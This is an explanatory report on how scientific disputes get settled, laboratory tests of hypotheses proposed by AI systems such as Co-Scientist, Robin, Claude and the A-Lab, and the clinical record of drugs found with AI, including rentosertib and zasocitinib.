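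In April 2026, Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, pooled the trials of seven antibodies against amyloid and concluded that the drugs make little meaningful difference. Lasserson and Sarkar (2026), in *Competing values, conflicting views*, give the average benefit as 0.85 points on a common test of thinking and memory, which usually has 70 points or more. Frederiksen, Boada and colleagues (2026), in *Class-level aggregation obscures clinically relevant heterogeneity in anti-amyloid antibody trials*, objected to treating the antibodies as one group.

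They have a point, because most of the seven antibodies cleared the amyloid only partly or not at all. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease*, an appraisal of the review for neurologists, therefore argues that the review's average result is weak evidence about whether clearing amyloid works. The appraisal also notes that, even taken separately, lecanemab and donanemab fall short of the usual thresholds for a benefit that matters to patients, and cause more brain swelling than the average antibody in the review.

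The thresholds for a meaningful benefit are disputable too. Researchers often use 1 to 2 points on the 18-point scale. In the lecanemab trial, the placebo group declined by only about 1.7 points, so a drug would have had to prevent about 60% of the decline to reach the 1-point threshold. The half-point benefit at 18 months could become important if it keeps growing, but probably won't if it stays the same. Longer trials could show whether it grows.

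Trials of antibodies that clear amyloid support the claim that it contributes to Alzheimer's. They are weaker evidence that it is the main cause, since patients still declined about 70% as much as those on placebo after the drugs cleared most of their amyloid. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis can again say that treatment came too late, and a trial called AHEAD 3-45 is testing this by giving lecanemab to people who have amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. If the people given lecanemab decline as fast as those on placebo, amyloid will be much harder to defend as the main cause.

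### Disputes that ended

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, thought a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, caused many of them. Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. Randomised trials were more persuasive. In a 1993 trial, ulcers of the upper intestine came back within a year in 8% of patients who had taken antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug, and in 86% of those who had taken only the acid-reducing drug. A difference that large would be detectable with fewer than ten patients per group. The US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994.

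The dispute over whether hormone therapy prevents heart disease ended because investigators could randomise a treatment that women had previously chosen. In observational studies, women who took hormones after the menopause had roughly 40% less heart disease than women who did not. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative reported a trial of 16,608 women, in which those who took oestrogen and progestin had 29% more heart disease than those on placebo (95% confidence interval 2% to 63% more). Even the low end of that interval ruled out a 40% benefit. The women who took hormones in the earlier studies were probably already healthier and richer.

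A narrower dispute continued because the women in the trial were 63 on average, and some doctors think hormones are safer for the heart if women start them soon after the menopause. In November 2025, partly for this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove its most prominent warnings from these drugs. The trial settled whether doctors should prescribe this combination to protect older women's hearts, but it was less informative about women of 50.

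Physicists have also resolved a conflict between precise measurements of the proton's radius. In 2010, a new method gave a value about 4% below the accepted one, a gap far larger than the stated errors. By 2019, two further experiments with different methods had also found the smaller value, and most physicists accepted it without a full explanation of what had gone wrong in the older experiments. The neutron dispute could end the same way if more beam experiments agree with J-PARC.

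### What would settle the open questions

Better reasoning can remove some causes of disagreement without any new data. Anyone who checked Weber's code could have found his programming error, and Card and Krueger found the effect of the different reporting periods in existing records. Someone could have noticed by reasoning alone that it was a mistake to count sick former drinkers as abstainers. The new idea of using genes to study alcohol got more information out of blood samples and health records. AI systems that are good at checking analyses or suggesting new ones could help with such problems.

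New hypotheses help most when nobody has thought of the right one and the test is quick, as with ulcers. They are less useful for the neutron lifetime and the Hubble constant, because physicists already have many explanations and too few measurements to choose between them. Getting those measurements requires building another beam experiment or observing more distant galaxies. Amyloid research would take years even with faster analysis, because researchers need to follow patients as the disease progresses.

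No government is likely to run the experiment that minimum wage research needs. A state could raise the minimum first in counties picked at random, but workers and employers would object to the unequal treatment, and some would cross the county line. The economist John Horton did randomise minimum wages on a website for freelancers. Employers bought fewer hours of work and hired more productive people, but a restaurant can't replace its cooks as easily as employers on the website can choose another programmer. Economists could still agree before the next increase on how to count jobs and which states to compare. They would then at least know whether their remaining disagreement was about the data or the comparison.

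Part of the Alzheimer's dispute is about value judgments rather than facts. Two doctors can agree that lecanemab delays decline by five months and still disagree about whether that is worth regular infusions, repeated brain scans and a risk of swelling in the brain. Patients will disagree too, depending on what they hope to do with the five months.

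## Laboratory tests of AI-generated hypotheses and experimental designs

Laboratories have tested a small number of hypotheses generated by AI systems, and several held up. These results show that AI systems can propose true hypotheses worth testing, but not how often they do, because most of the published cases are single successes. In one well-known case, a robotic laboratory reported dozens of new materials, but critics concluded that it had found none.

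### A match with an unpublished result

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade studying small pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry antibiotic resistance. They wanted to know how the same pieces reach so many different species. Their answer, which they had not yet published, was that the pieces take tails from several viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses use their tails to attach to their hosts, and each kind of tail fits only some species, so taking tails from several viruses lets the pieces enter several species.

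In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google DeepMind reports that the system returned five explanations within two days and that the top one was the team's own. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the system had accessed his computer, which it had not.

This was a blind prediction of a sort, but the answer was less secret than in CASP. Critics pointed out that Penadés's team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Co-Scientist still had to work out that they take tails from different viruses, and that this is how they change hosts. That is a useful step, but much smaller than a decade of work, and the team presumably spent much of the decade on experiments, which Co-Scientist didn't do. Penadés also knew the answer when he wrote the question,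 so he could easily have hinted at it without meaning to.

One match can't show how often Co-Scientist is right. Google could find out by asking a hundred laboratories for questions they have answered but not published, and having a person who doesn't know the answer write each prompt.

### Drugs that worked in cells

The liver fibrosis case is a better test because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted to find existing drugs that might treat the condition, in which scar tissue builds up in the liver. He chose two drugs from the literature and his own experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted liver cell regeneration.

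All five drugs went through the same tests, so the comparison was fair, but it was very small. The two drugs that worked were both from Co-Scientist's list, which would happen 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4) if it made no difference who had chosen them. Two successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. If two-thirds of Co-Scientist's choices work and one-third of an expert's do, Peltz would have needed more than 30 drugs on each list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. He would also have needed more than one expert, since another liver specialist might have chosen better.

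These tests used cells in a dish in place of a patient's liver, so they couldn't show whether the drugs would reach the liver at a safe dose or help a person who has had scarring for twenty years.

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, took a similar approach to dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that can cause blindness as cells at the back of the eye die. In 2025 it described Robin, a system that combines agents for searching the literature with an agent for analysing data. Robin proposed helping the cells that support the retina to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. FutureHouse's scientists tested the drugs in cells and gave Robin the results. Robin then suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil helped the cells clear more debris.

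Robin used the first round of results to choose the second, which Co-Scientist did not do in either of its cases. But the experiments compared treated cells with untreated ones, not with cells given drugs that human experts had picked. They also did not show whether clearing more debris saves anyone's sight. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that people still specified the problem and decided what would count as success.

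### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system. The company had asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20.

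One agent noticed that, in certain viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for the enzyme sits beside a long row of repeated DNA. Each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long, and a partner gene lies nearby. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART in Anthropic's preprint on the work, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

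Some of Anthropic's claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone can check that the repeats exist, because the DNA is public. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) notes that other researchers published the genome of one such virus in 2021 and identified the enzyme, but didn't describe the repeats or the partner gene.

The next claim is that the repeats do something. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's scientists reanalysed another group's 2022 data on infected bacteria and found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again. They have not shown that the supposed enzyme is active or uses these RNAs, or what the system is for.

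Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but nobody has tested this. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

The most disputed claim is who found the pattern. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his own unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) adds that he kept dissertation drafts on a private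 Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that the company used it. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than Anthropic's account suggests.

This dispute hardly affects the claim about the virus, since two groups finding the same repeats independently would be further reason to believe the repeats are there. It matters a great deal for the claim about Claude, for the same reason that CASP keeps its structures secret. If information about the pattern had reached the model or its prompt, the discovery would show little about what Claude can notice unaided. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet judge whether this happened.

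In one experiment, Anthropic gave seven of its models the same viral DNA and asked for a description. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models identified its repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of these attempts, that model never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. So a current model can identify this pattern without being told about it, provided it reads the DNA.

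These figures measure the statistical power of the search. To judge the agents' 20 reports, a reader also needs the false positive rate, which is how often an agent would describe ordinary DNA as remarkable. The best way to estimate it would be to mix the 20 with reports on ordinary stretches of DNA and have the laboratory test them all.

### The A-Lab dispute

People did the testing for the other AI systems in these cases, but the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, automated the testing as well. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

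The targets were inorganic crystals that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. For each target, a program trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Other programs identified what the product contained. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system chose a new recipe and tried again.

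X-rays scatter from a crystal most strongly at certain angles, so each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, a chemist calculates the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated peaks fit the measured ones. This takes judgement because different structures can have nearly the same peaks.

The critics, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, examined each product and concluded in a 2024 paper that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Some of the software's fits were so poor that a trained chemist would have rejected them. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds that the software had mistaken for new ones.

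Most of these mistakes concerned disorder. Suppose a predicted compound and a known one both contain equal numbers of two similar metals. The metals alternate in a regular pattern in the predicted compound, but in the known one each position holds one metal or the other at random. Both crystals produce the same strong X-ray peaks. The ordered one also produces a few weak peaks, and their absence shows that the metals are mixed at random. A program that considers only ordered structures will fit the strong peaks well, and the missing weak peaks will worsen the fit only slightly, so the program will misidentify the known compound as the new one.

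Ceder replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, because they did choose recipes and make dozens of compounds with little help. But the paper had claimed new materials, and in his reply he didn't provide the missing evidence for them.

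The software that counted the A-Lab's successes assumed that each element has its own place in the crystal, as did the calculations that chose the targets. The 71% success rate had seemed real because the A-Lab also reported its failures, which most AI success stories don't. Running the laboratory for another year would have produced more successes that relied on the same assumption. Ding and colleagues similarly conclude that success in such a laboratory depends on whether its measurements can be trusted to identify the product.

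The team could have found the problem with a simple control: running the software on X-ray patterns from known disordered compounds and counting how often it identified a new ordered compound. Automated checks need to be tested on cases where the right answer is "no".

### Success stories without the failures

To judge an AI system from its published successes, a reader needs to know how many hypotheses it proposed, how many of these were tested in the laboratory, and how many of those passed. Suppose two companies each give an AI system to 200 laboratories, and one system's best hypothesis is right in 150 of the laboratories and the other's in 3. If each company publishes only its three most impressive successes, the two announcements will look much the same.

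Dividing the number of successes by the number of proposals can also mislead. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Bisht and colleagues report that laboratories had already made 736 of the structures independently when the predictions came out. That ratio, about one in 3,000, isn't a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the others. A better guide is a review they cite, in which the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri assessed whether the proposed structures were new, possible to make and useful. The overwhelming majority failed at least one of these criteria.

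The choice of which hypotheses to test also affects the success rate. Peltz's laboratory could test five drugs, and Anthropic's agents wrote up 20 systems out of 3,500. If people discard the weak candidates first, the success rate partly reflects their judgment. This matters to someone deciding how much to rely on the next list without an expert to go through it, though not to someone who just wants a new drug.

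Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register every hypothesis in a public database before any simulation or automated experiment tests it. Human researchers often resist preregistration because it is extra work, but a program can do it in a single step. A missing entry would therefore suggest that someone had left it out on purpose. The database would also collect failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish, so future systems could learn from them.

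### Research ideas before and after the work

Because testing is expensive, researchers sometimes ask experts how good an AI system's ideas look instead of testing them. Chenglei Si and colleagues did this in 2024 with ideas for research on language models. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the AI-generated ones as more novel than those by human researchers.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si's group then tested whether the ratings predicted how the finished projects would score. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts scored the projects blind on a ten-point scale. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in score.

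| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before researchers carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas had clearly lost their lead. Ideas were assigned to researchers at random, so it is unlikely that the AI ideas lost their lead because they went to worse researchers.

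Reviewers of a proposal must guess whether it will work, whereas reviewers of a finished project can see the results and notice missing comparisons. The way the AI ideas were chosen probably increased the drop in their scores. For each topic, the system generated 4,000 rough ideas, removed duplicates and ran a tournament in which a language model picked the better idea from each pair. This favours ideas that sound good on paper, which is also what reviewers of proposals judge. As in the noisy screens of compounds, the top-scoring candidate out of many tends to be worse than its score.

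The experiment covered only one field, in which carrying out an idea means running computer experiments, and the ideas came from a 2024 model. Newer models may propose better ideas. But even expert reviewers' ratings were unreliable in this experiment, so a newer model's ideas would need the same test even if they were rated higher.

Using another AI system as the judge is even cheaper but probably less reliable. Ding and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a language model with chemistry tools, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones. Human experts do somewhat better at predicting which published findings will replicate, but they can read a finished study, which gives them much more information than a hypothesis does.

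### Twelve models with similar hypotheses

Bisht and colleagues tested whether asking several AI systems gives a laboratory a wider choice of hypotheses. They gave 102 papers on materials science and biology to 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and each model proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper.

To compare the hypotheses, the researchers turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the materials papers, the similarity between two hypotheses averaged 0.72 when they came from the same model and 0.64 when they came from different companies' models. For the biology papers, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69.

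They also estimated how many distinct hypotheses each set contained, counting ten identical hypotheses as one and ten unrelated ones as ten. Ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 for materials and 2.6 for biology. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised these figures only to 3.6 and 3.1.

Some similarity is inevitable, because every hypothesis about a paper on batteries will mention batteries. Ten human scientists who read the same paper might also propose similar things, and without a human comparison it is hard to say that the models are unusually narrow. Bisht and colleagues suspect that companies narrow their models' ideas by training them to give answers people prefer. The results are consistent with this, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the hypotheses may be similar because the models were trained on the same literature.

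Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that a hypothesis is true. If five systems recommend the same battery material, they may share the same blind spot, much as repeated surveys of food and blood pressure share the same confounding. A laboratory that wants more varied suggestions gains little by asking a second model and may do better to ask a specialist in a neglected class of materials.

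### Designing a test that separates hypotheses

A good hypothesis still needs an experiment that could count against it. Suppose a drug reduces the amount of collagen that cells make in a dish, and two explanations are equally likely: the drug blocks an enzyme that drives scarring, or it poisons the cells so that they make less of everything.

One researcher tries a higher dose and expects even less collagen. That result has a 90% chance of occurring if the drug blocks the enzyme and an 80% chance if it is a poison, so seeing it raises the probability that the drug blocks the enzyme only from 50% to 53%. Another researcher measures a protein unrelated to scarring and expects no change. That result has a 90% chance of occurring if the drug blocks the enzyme but only a 20% chance if it is a poison. Seeing it raises the probability from 50% to 82%, so the second experiment distinguishes the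 explanations much better, even though both predictions were correct.

Computers could choose such experiments long before language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot his group built to study yeast genes. Adam stored rival hypotheses as logical statements, picked experiments whose outcomes would distinguish them, ran those experiments, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. In a test published in 2004, this method of choosing experiments cost a third as much as always doing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It performed about as well as people did.

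Adam could do this because its hypotheses came from a known map of yeast chemistry, so it could calculate what each one predicted. In most research, someone has to think of the rival explanations first, as with the poisoned cells. Robin made a promising start when it suggested measuring which genes ripasudil-like drugs switch on. The result pointed to a possible mechanism, but this is only one example, and it didn't rule out any explanation.

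Tests on many tasks are less encouraging. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García and colleagues, 2026) examined agents in eight scientific domains. Bisht and colleagues report that, across its more than 25,000 runs, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after evidence against it in only 26% of cases. One agent that had to identify a molecule proposed a structure that predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measurement showed three. The agent noted the mismatch and still gave the same structure as its final answer.

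An agent can also run many tests without learning from them. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its stated beliefs. Under a stricter procedure that required it to link every change of belief to a piece of evidence, the agent completed the full cycle, including belief updates. These links make the reasoning easier to inspect, but the agent still decided what the evidence meant.

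*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested the same weakness by altering the data. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. They therefore both noticed the problem and dropped the answer in at most 6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the agents that kept their answer never mentioned a conflict, so they didn't appear to be distrusting the data for contradicting established biology, which a scientist may have good reason to do. One of the agents ran Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, so the fault isn't limited to old models.

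### A false hypothesis or a failed procedure

When an experiment finds no effect, the hypothesis may be false or the procedure may have failed. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the experiment has a 30% chance of failing and showing no effect regardless. After such a result, the hypothesis still has a 23% chance of being true. A control with a known effect shows whether the experiment worked. If the control works, the hypothesis is almost certainly false, assuming a working experiment would have detected the effect. If the control fails, the chance returns to 50% and the researchers have to repeat the experiment.

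Little research has measured whether AI systems can make this distinction, but some have failed to. One of the agents that Ríos-García's group studied was simulating how atoms move. The simulation crashed because the agent had entered the name of a folder where the program needed a file, but the agent blamed how fast it was heating the atoms. It got three errors and never revised any of its six hypotheses. A person who had used the software before would probably have checked the file name first.

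Bisht and colleagues argue that this kind of knowledge is scarce in the text that models learn from. Papers rarely mention that a reagent varies between suppliers or that a particular curve usually means a bad electrical contact. Bisht and colleagues cite a study in which a program trained on a laboratory's unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. If this result holds more widely, AI systems could get much better at diagnosing failed experiments once laboratories record them.

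An agent can also fail to notice that part of an experiment never happened. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an agent running Claude Fable 5 that wrote a program to check whether it had finished all its planned runs. It based the program on an incomplete schedule, so the program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews and never compared it with the original plan.

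The A-Lab's 17 failures raise the same question. A compound the robots failed to make might have been unstable, in which case the prediction was false. But the reaction might also have been too slow, or a starting material might have evaporated. Szymanski and colleagues sorted the failures into such causes themselves and judged that most came from slow reactions. To confirm this for any one compound, someone would have to make it by heating the powders for longer or using another method. If that also failed, a better recipe might still exist.

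## Clinical trials of drugs found with AI

A compound that helps cells in a dish, as ripasudil did, may do nothing for a patient or even cause harm. Drug companies test for this in clinical trials, which take years, and most drugs fail them. Drugs found with AI seem to pass the first trials, which test safety, somewhat more often than other drugs. There is no good evidence yet that they are more likely to work. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, whose editors last checked it on 18 November 2026, lists no drug found with AI that has full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

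### What each phase tests

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. AIAIAI.FYI gives these typical figures from the FDA.

| Phase | Participants | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | At most a few hundred patients | Are there signs that it works, and what side effects does it have? | From a few months to two years | About 33% |
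| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the alternative, and does it stay safe when many people take it? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a drug entering phase 1 a 6% or 7% chance of getting through all three phases. Other counts are higher. A Reuters report on the news site KSL (2026) says regulators approve about 12% of candidates, and that this share has changed little in decades. The odds also depend on the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives cancer drugs less than a 5% chance.

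Phase 1 volunteers are often healthy, so a phase 1 trial can't show whether a drug treats a disease, and even a pill with no active ingredient would pass easily. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs and eliminates it. Phase 2 tests the idea behind the drug, for instance that blocking a certain enzyme slows scarring.

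### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of whether AI can find a new way to treat a disease. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to choose an enzyme called TNIK as a target, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. The company then compared the drug with a placebo in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy volunteers.

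Insilico took 30 months to get from the start of its search for a target to the end of phase 1, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. *AI in Drug Discovery* notes that drug developers often need three to six years just to get from a target to phase 1. On those figures, Insilico saved at least six months and perhaps more than three years.

Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results of the next trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. This phase 2a trial (a small, early phase 2 trial) ran for 12 weeks. Of the 71 patients, 17 took a placebo and 54 took rentosertib, in three dose groups of 18. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* adds that the trial took place in China and that patients stayed on their usual medicines.

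AJMC reports that patients on 60 mg of rentosertib once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml of forced vital capacity, with a 95% interval from 10.9 to 185.9 ml. The placebo group lost an average of 20.3 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml. The difference between the groups is 118.7 ml, with an interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml after combining the two margins of error, so the trial doesn't rule out that rentosertib has no effect on lung capacity.

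Some later accounts overstate the result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes a statistically significant gain of 98.4 ml "versus placebo", but 98.4 ml is the change in the treated group alone. The confidence interval for that change excludes zero, but the interval for the difference from placebo does not.

The estimate is also suspiciously large. In the nerandomilast trial, patients on placebo lost 183.5 ml in a year, or about 42 ml per 12 weeks if the loss was steady. A drug that stopped the decline would produce a difference of about 42 ml in 12 weeks, and a comparison of 18 patients with 17 would have about a 10% chance of detecting it. For the true difference to be 119 ml, rentosertib would have to restore lost lung capacity, which no approved drug does. That is possible, but luck probably accounts for much of the 119 ml.

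The trial was also too small to show much about safety. Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the drug could also have caused it. Liver toxicity was one of the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in a phase 3 trial had taken the drug that September. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is the annual rate of decline in forced vital capacity. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, so the trial would take about twice as long as getting from the target to the candidate drug.

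If the company divides the patients equally between drug and placebo, and the patients' readings vary as much as those in the nerandomilast trial, the phase 3 trial will have about a 60% chance of detecting a benefit as large as nerandomilast's. It would almost certainly detect a benefit of 119 ml, so a negative result would show that the phase 2a estimate was much too high. Rentosertib could still be as good as nerandomilast, which the FDA has approved.

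Even large trials can give puzzling results about dose. Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports on a phase 3 trial of another drug for the same disease, Bristol Myers Squibb's admilparant, with about 1,255 patients in three groups. The 60 mg dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the effect of the 120 mg dose was not statistically significant. The company had not yet published the size of either effect. Insilico describes a promising trend towards better results at higher doses of rentosertib, but a trend based on 18 patients per dose is weak evidence.

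Some companies hope that AI will let them skip part of this work. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic* reports that Sanofi used an AI-enabled approach to skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, lunsekimig, and says this saved at least a year. That helps if the dose is right, but the lung drugs show how a dose can go wrong. Pirfenidone made the lower dose of nerandomilast ineffective, and few people would have guessed that admilparant's higher dose would be the one to fall short.

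### Zasocitinib

Takeda's zasocitinib is much closer to approval. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin, and it blocks an enzyme called TYK2. Takeda (2026) reports two phase 3 trials in which doctors rated patients' skin after 16 weeks.

| Share of patients with clear or almost clear skin | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 71.4% | 69.2% |
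| Apremilast, an older pill | 32.1% | 29.7% |
| Placebo | 10.7% | 12.6% |

These differences are so large that about ten patients per group would usually be enough to show that zasocitinib works better than a placebo. Takeda's trials included nearly 3,000 patients, which helps to detect rarer harms. Serious adverse events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib in the first 16 weeks and fewer than 1% on placebo.

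In June 2026 Takeda announced that zasocitinib had also beaten Sotyktu, another pill that blocks TYK2. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts it in mid-March.

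### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

The people who worked on zasocitinib, which BioSpace calls "AI-designed", disagree about how much credit AI deserves. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI can "massively increase" the number of compounds that researchers design and screen. Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Reuters that human genetics had pointed to TYK2 and that machine learning had helped "polish" the molecule.

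Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug and sold it to Takeda for $4 billion, is even more cautious. According to AIAIAI.FYI, its head of research, Peter Tummino, said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug" for a molecule that dates from 2020. Nimbus had assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulations. BioPharma Dive reports that the company had been developing its own TYK2 inhibitor for a decade.

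What AI contributed to a drug matters more than whether the drug is labeled AI-discovered. Machine learning helped Nimbus design its molecule, and the phase 3 results are evidence that the molecule is good, but they are very little evidence of whether AI can work out what causes a disease. Researchers had chosen TYK2 as a target without AI, and there was already strong evidence that blocking it treats psoriasis, because the FDA had approved Sotyktu, which also blocks TYK2, before Nimbus announced its phase 2 results. Rentosertib is a riskier bet because both its molecule and its target came from AI.

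Liu (2026), in the Chinese newspaper report *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, says that China's regulator has conditionally approved a pill for mild and moderate COVID-19, which its developers describe as the country's first original drug found with AI assistance. Researchers at Westlake University and their partners took three and a half years from the first discovery work to the end of clinical trials.

A research team started with a library of 49 billion compounds and narrowed it to just over 100 by experiment, with some help from AI in setting up the screen. An AI model then picked nine to make and test, and six of them strongly blocked an enzyme that the COVID-19 virus needs to copy itself. That result is impressive only if most of the other compounds on the list would have failed, but the team didn't make those, which saved money. The enzyme was already a popular target for COVID-19 drugs. Huang Jing,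 a professor on the team, said that AI had cut costs but had not yet transformed drug development as a whole.

### Drugs that failed

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug from Exscientia and Sumitomo for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The companies dropped it after phase 1 despite its good safety profile. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies abandon drugs for many reasons, including doubts about whether they work, competition and strategy.

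Recursion's REC-994, a treatment for clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain, got further. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion then found limited efficacy, which contributed to a restructuring of its drug programmes. The same review reports that Exscientia stopped another programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect. The problem in that case was probably the target, so a better molecule would not have helped.

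Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The drug never got beyond an early-stage trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). A failure like this doesn't show that AI is bad at finding drugs, because most drugs fail however people find them.

### Success rates

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues made the first systematic count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, which had built their research around AI, and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in their count, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2.

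Four successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The FDA's typical figure for phase 2 is 33%, so we can't tell from these data whether AI has halved a drug's chances or doubled them.

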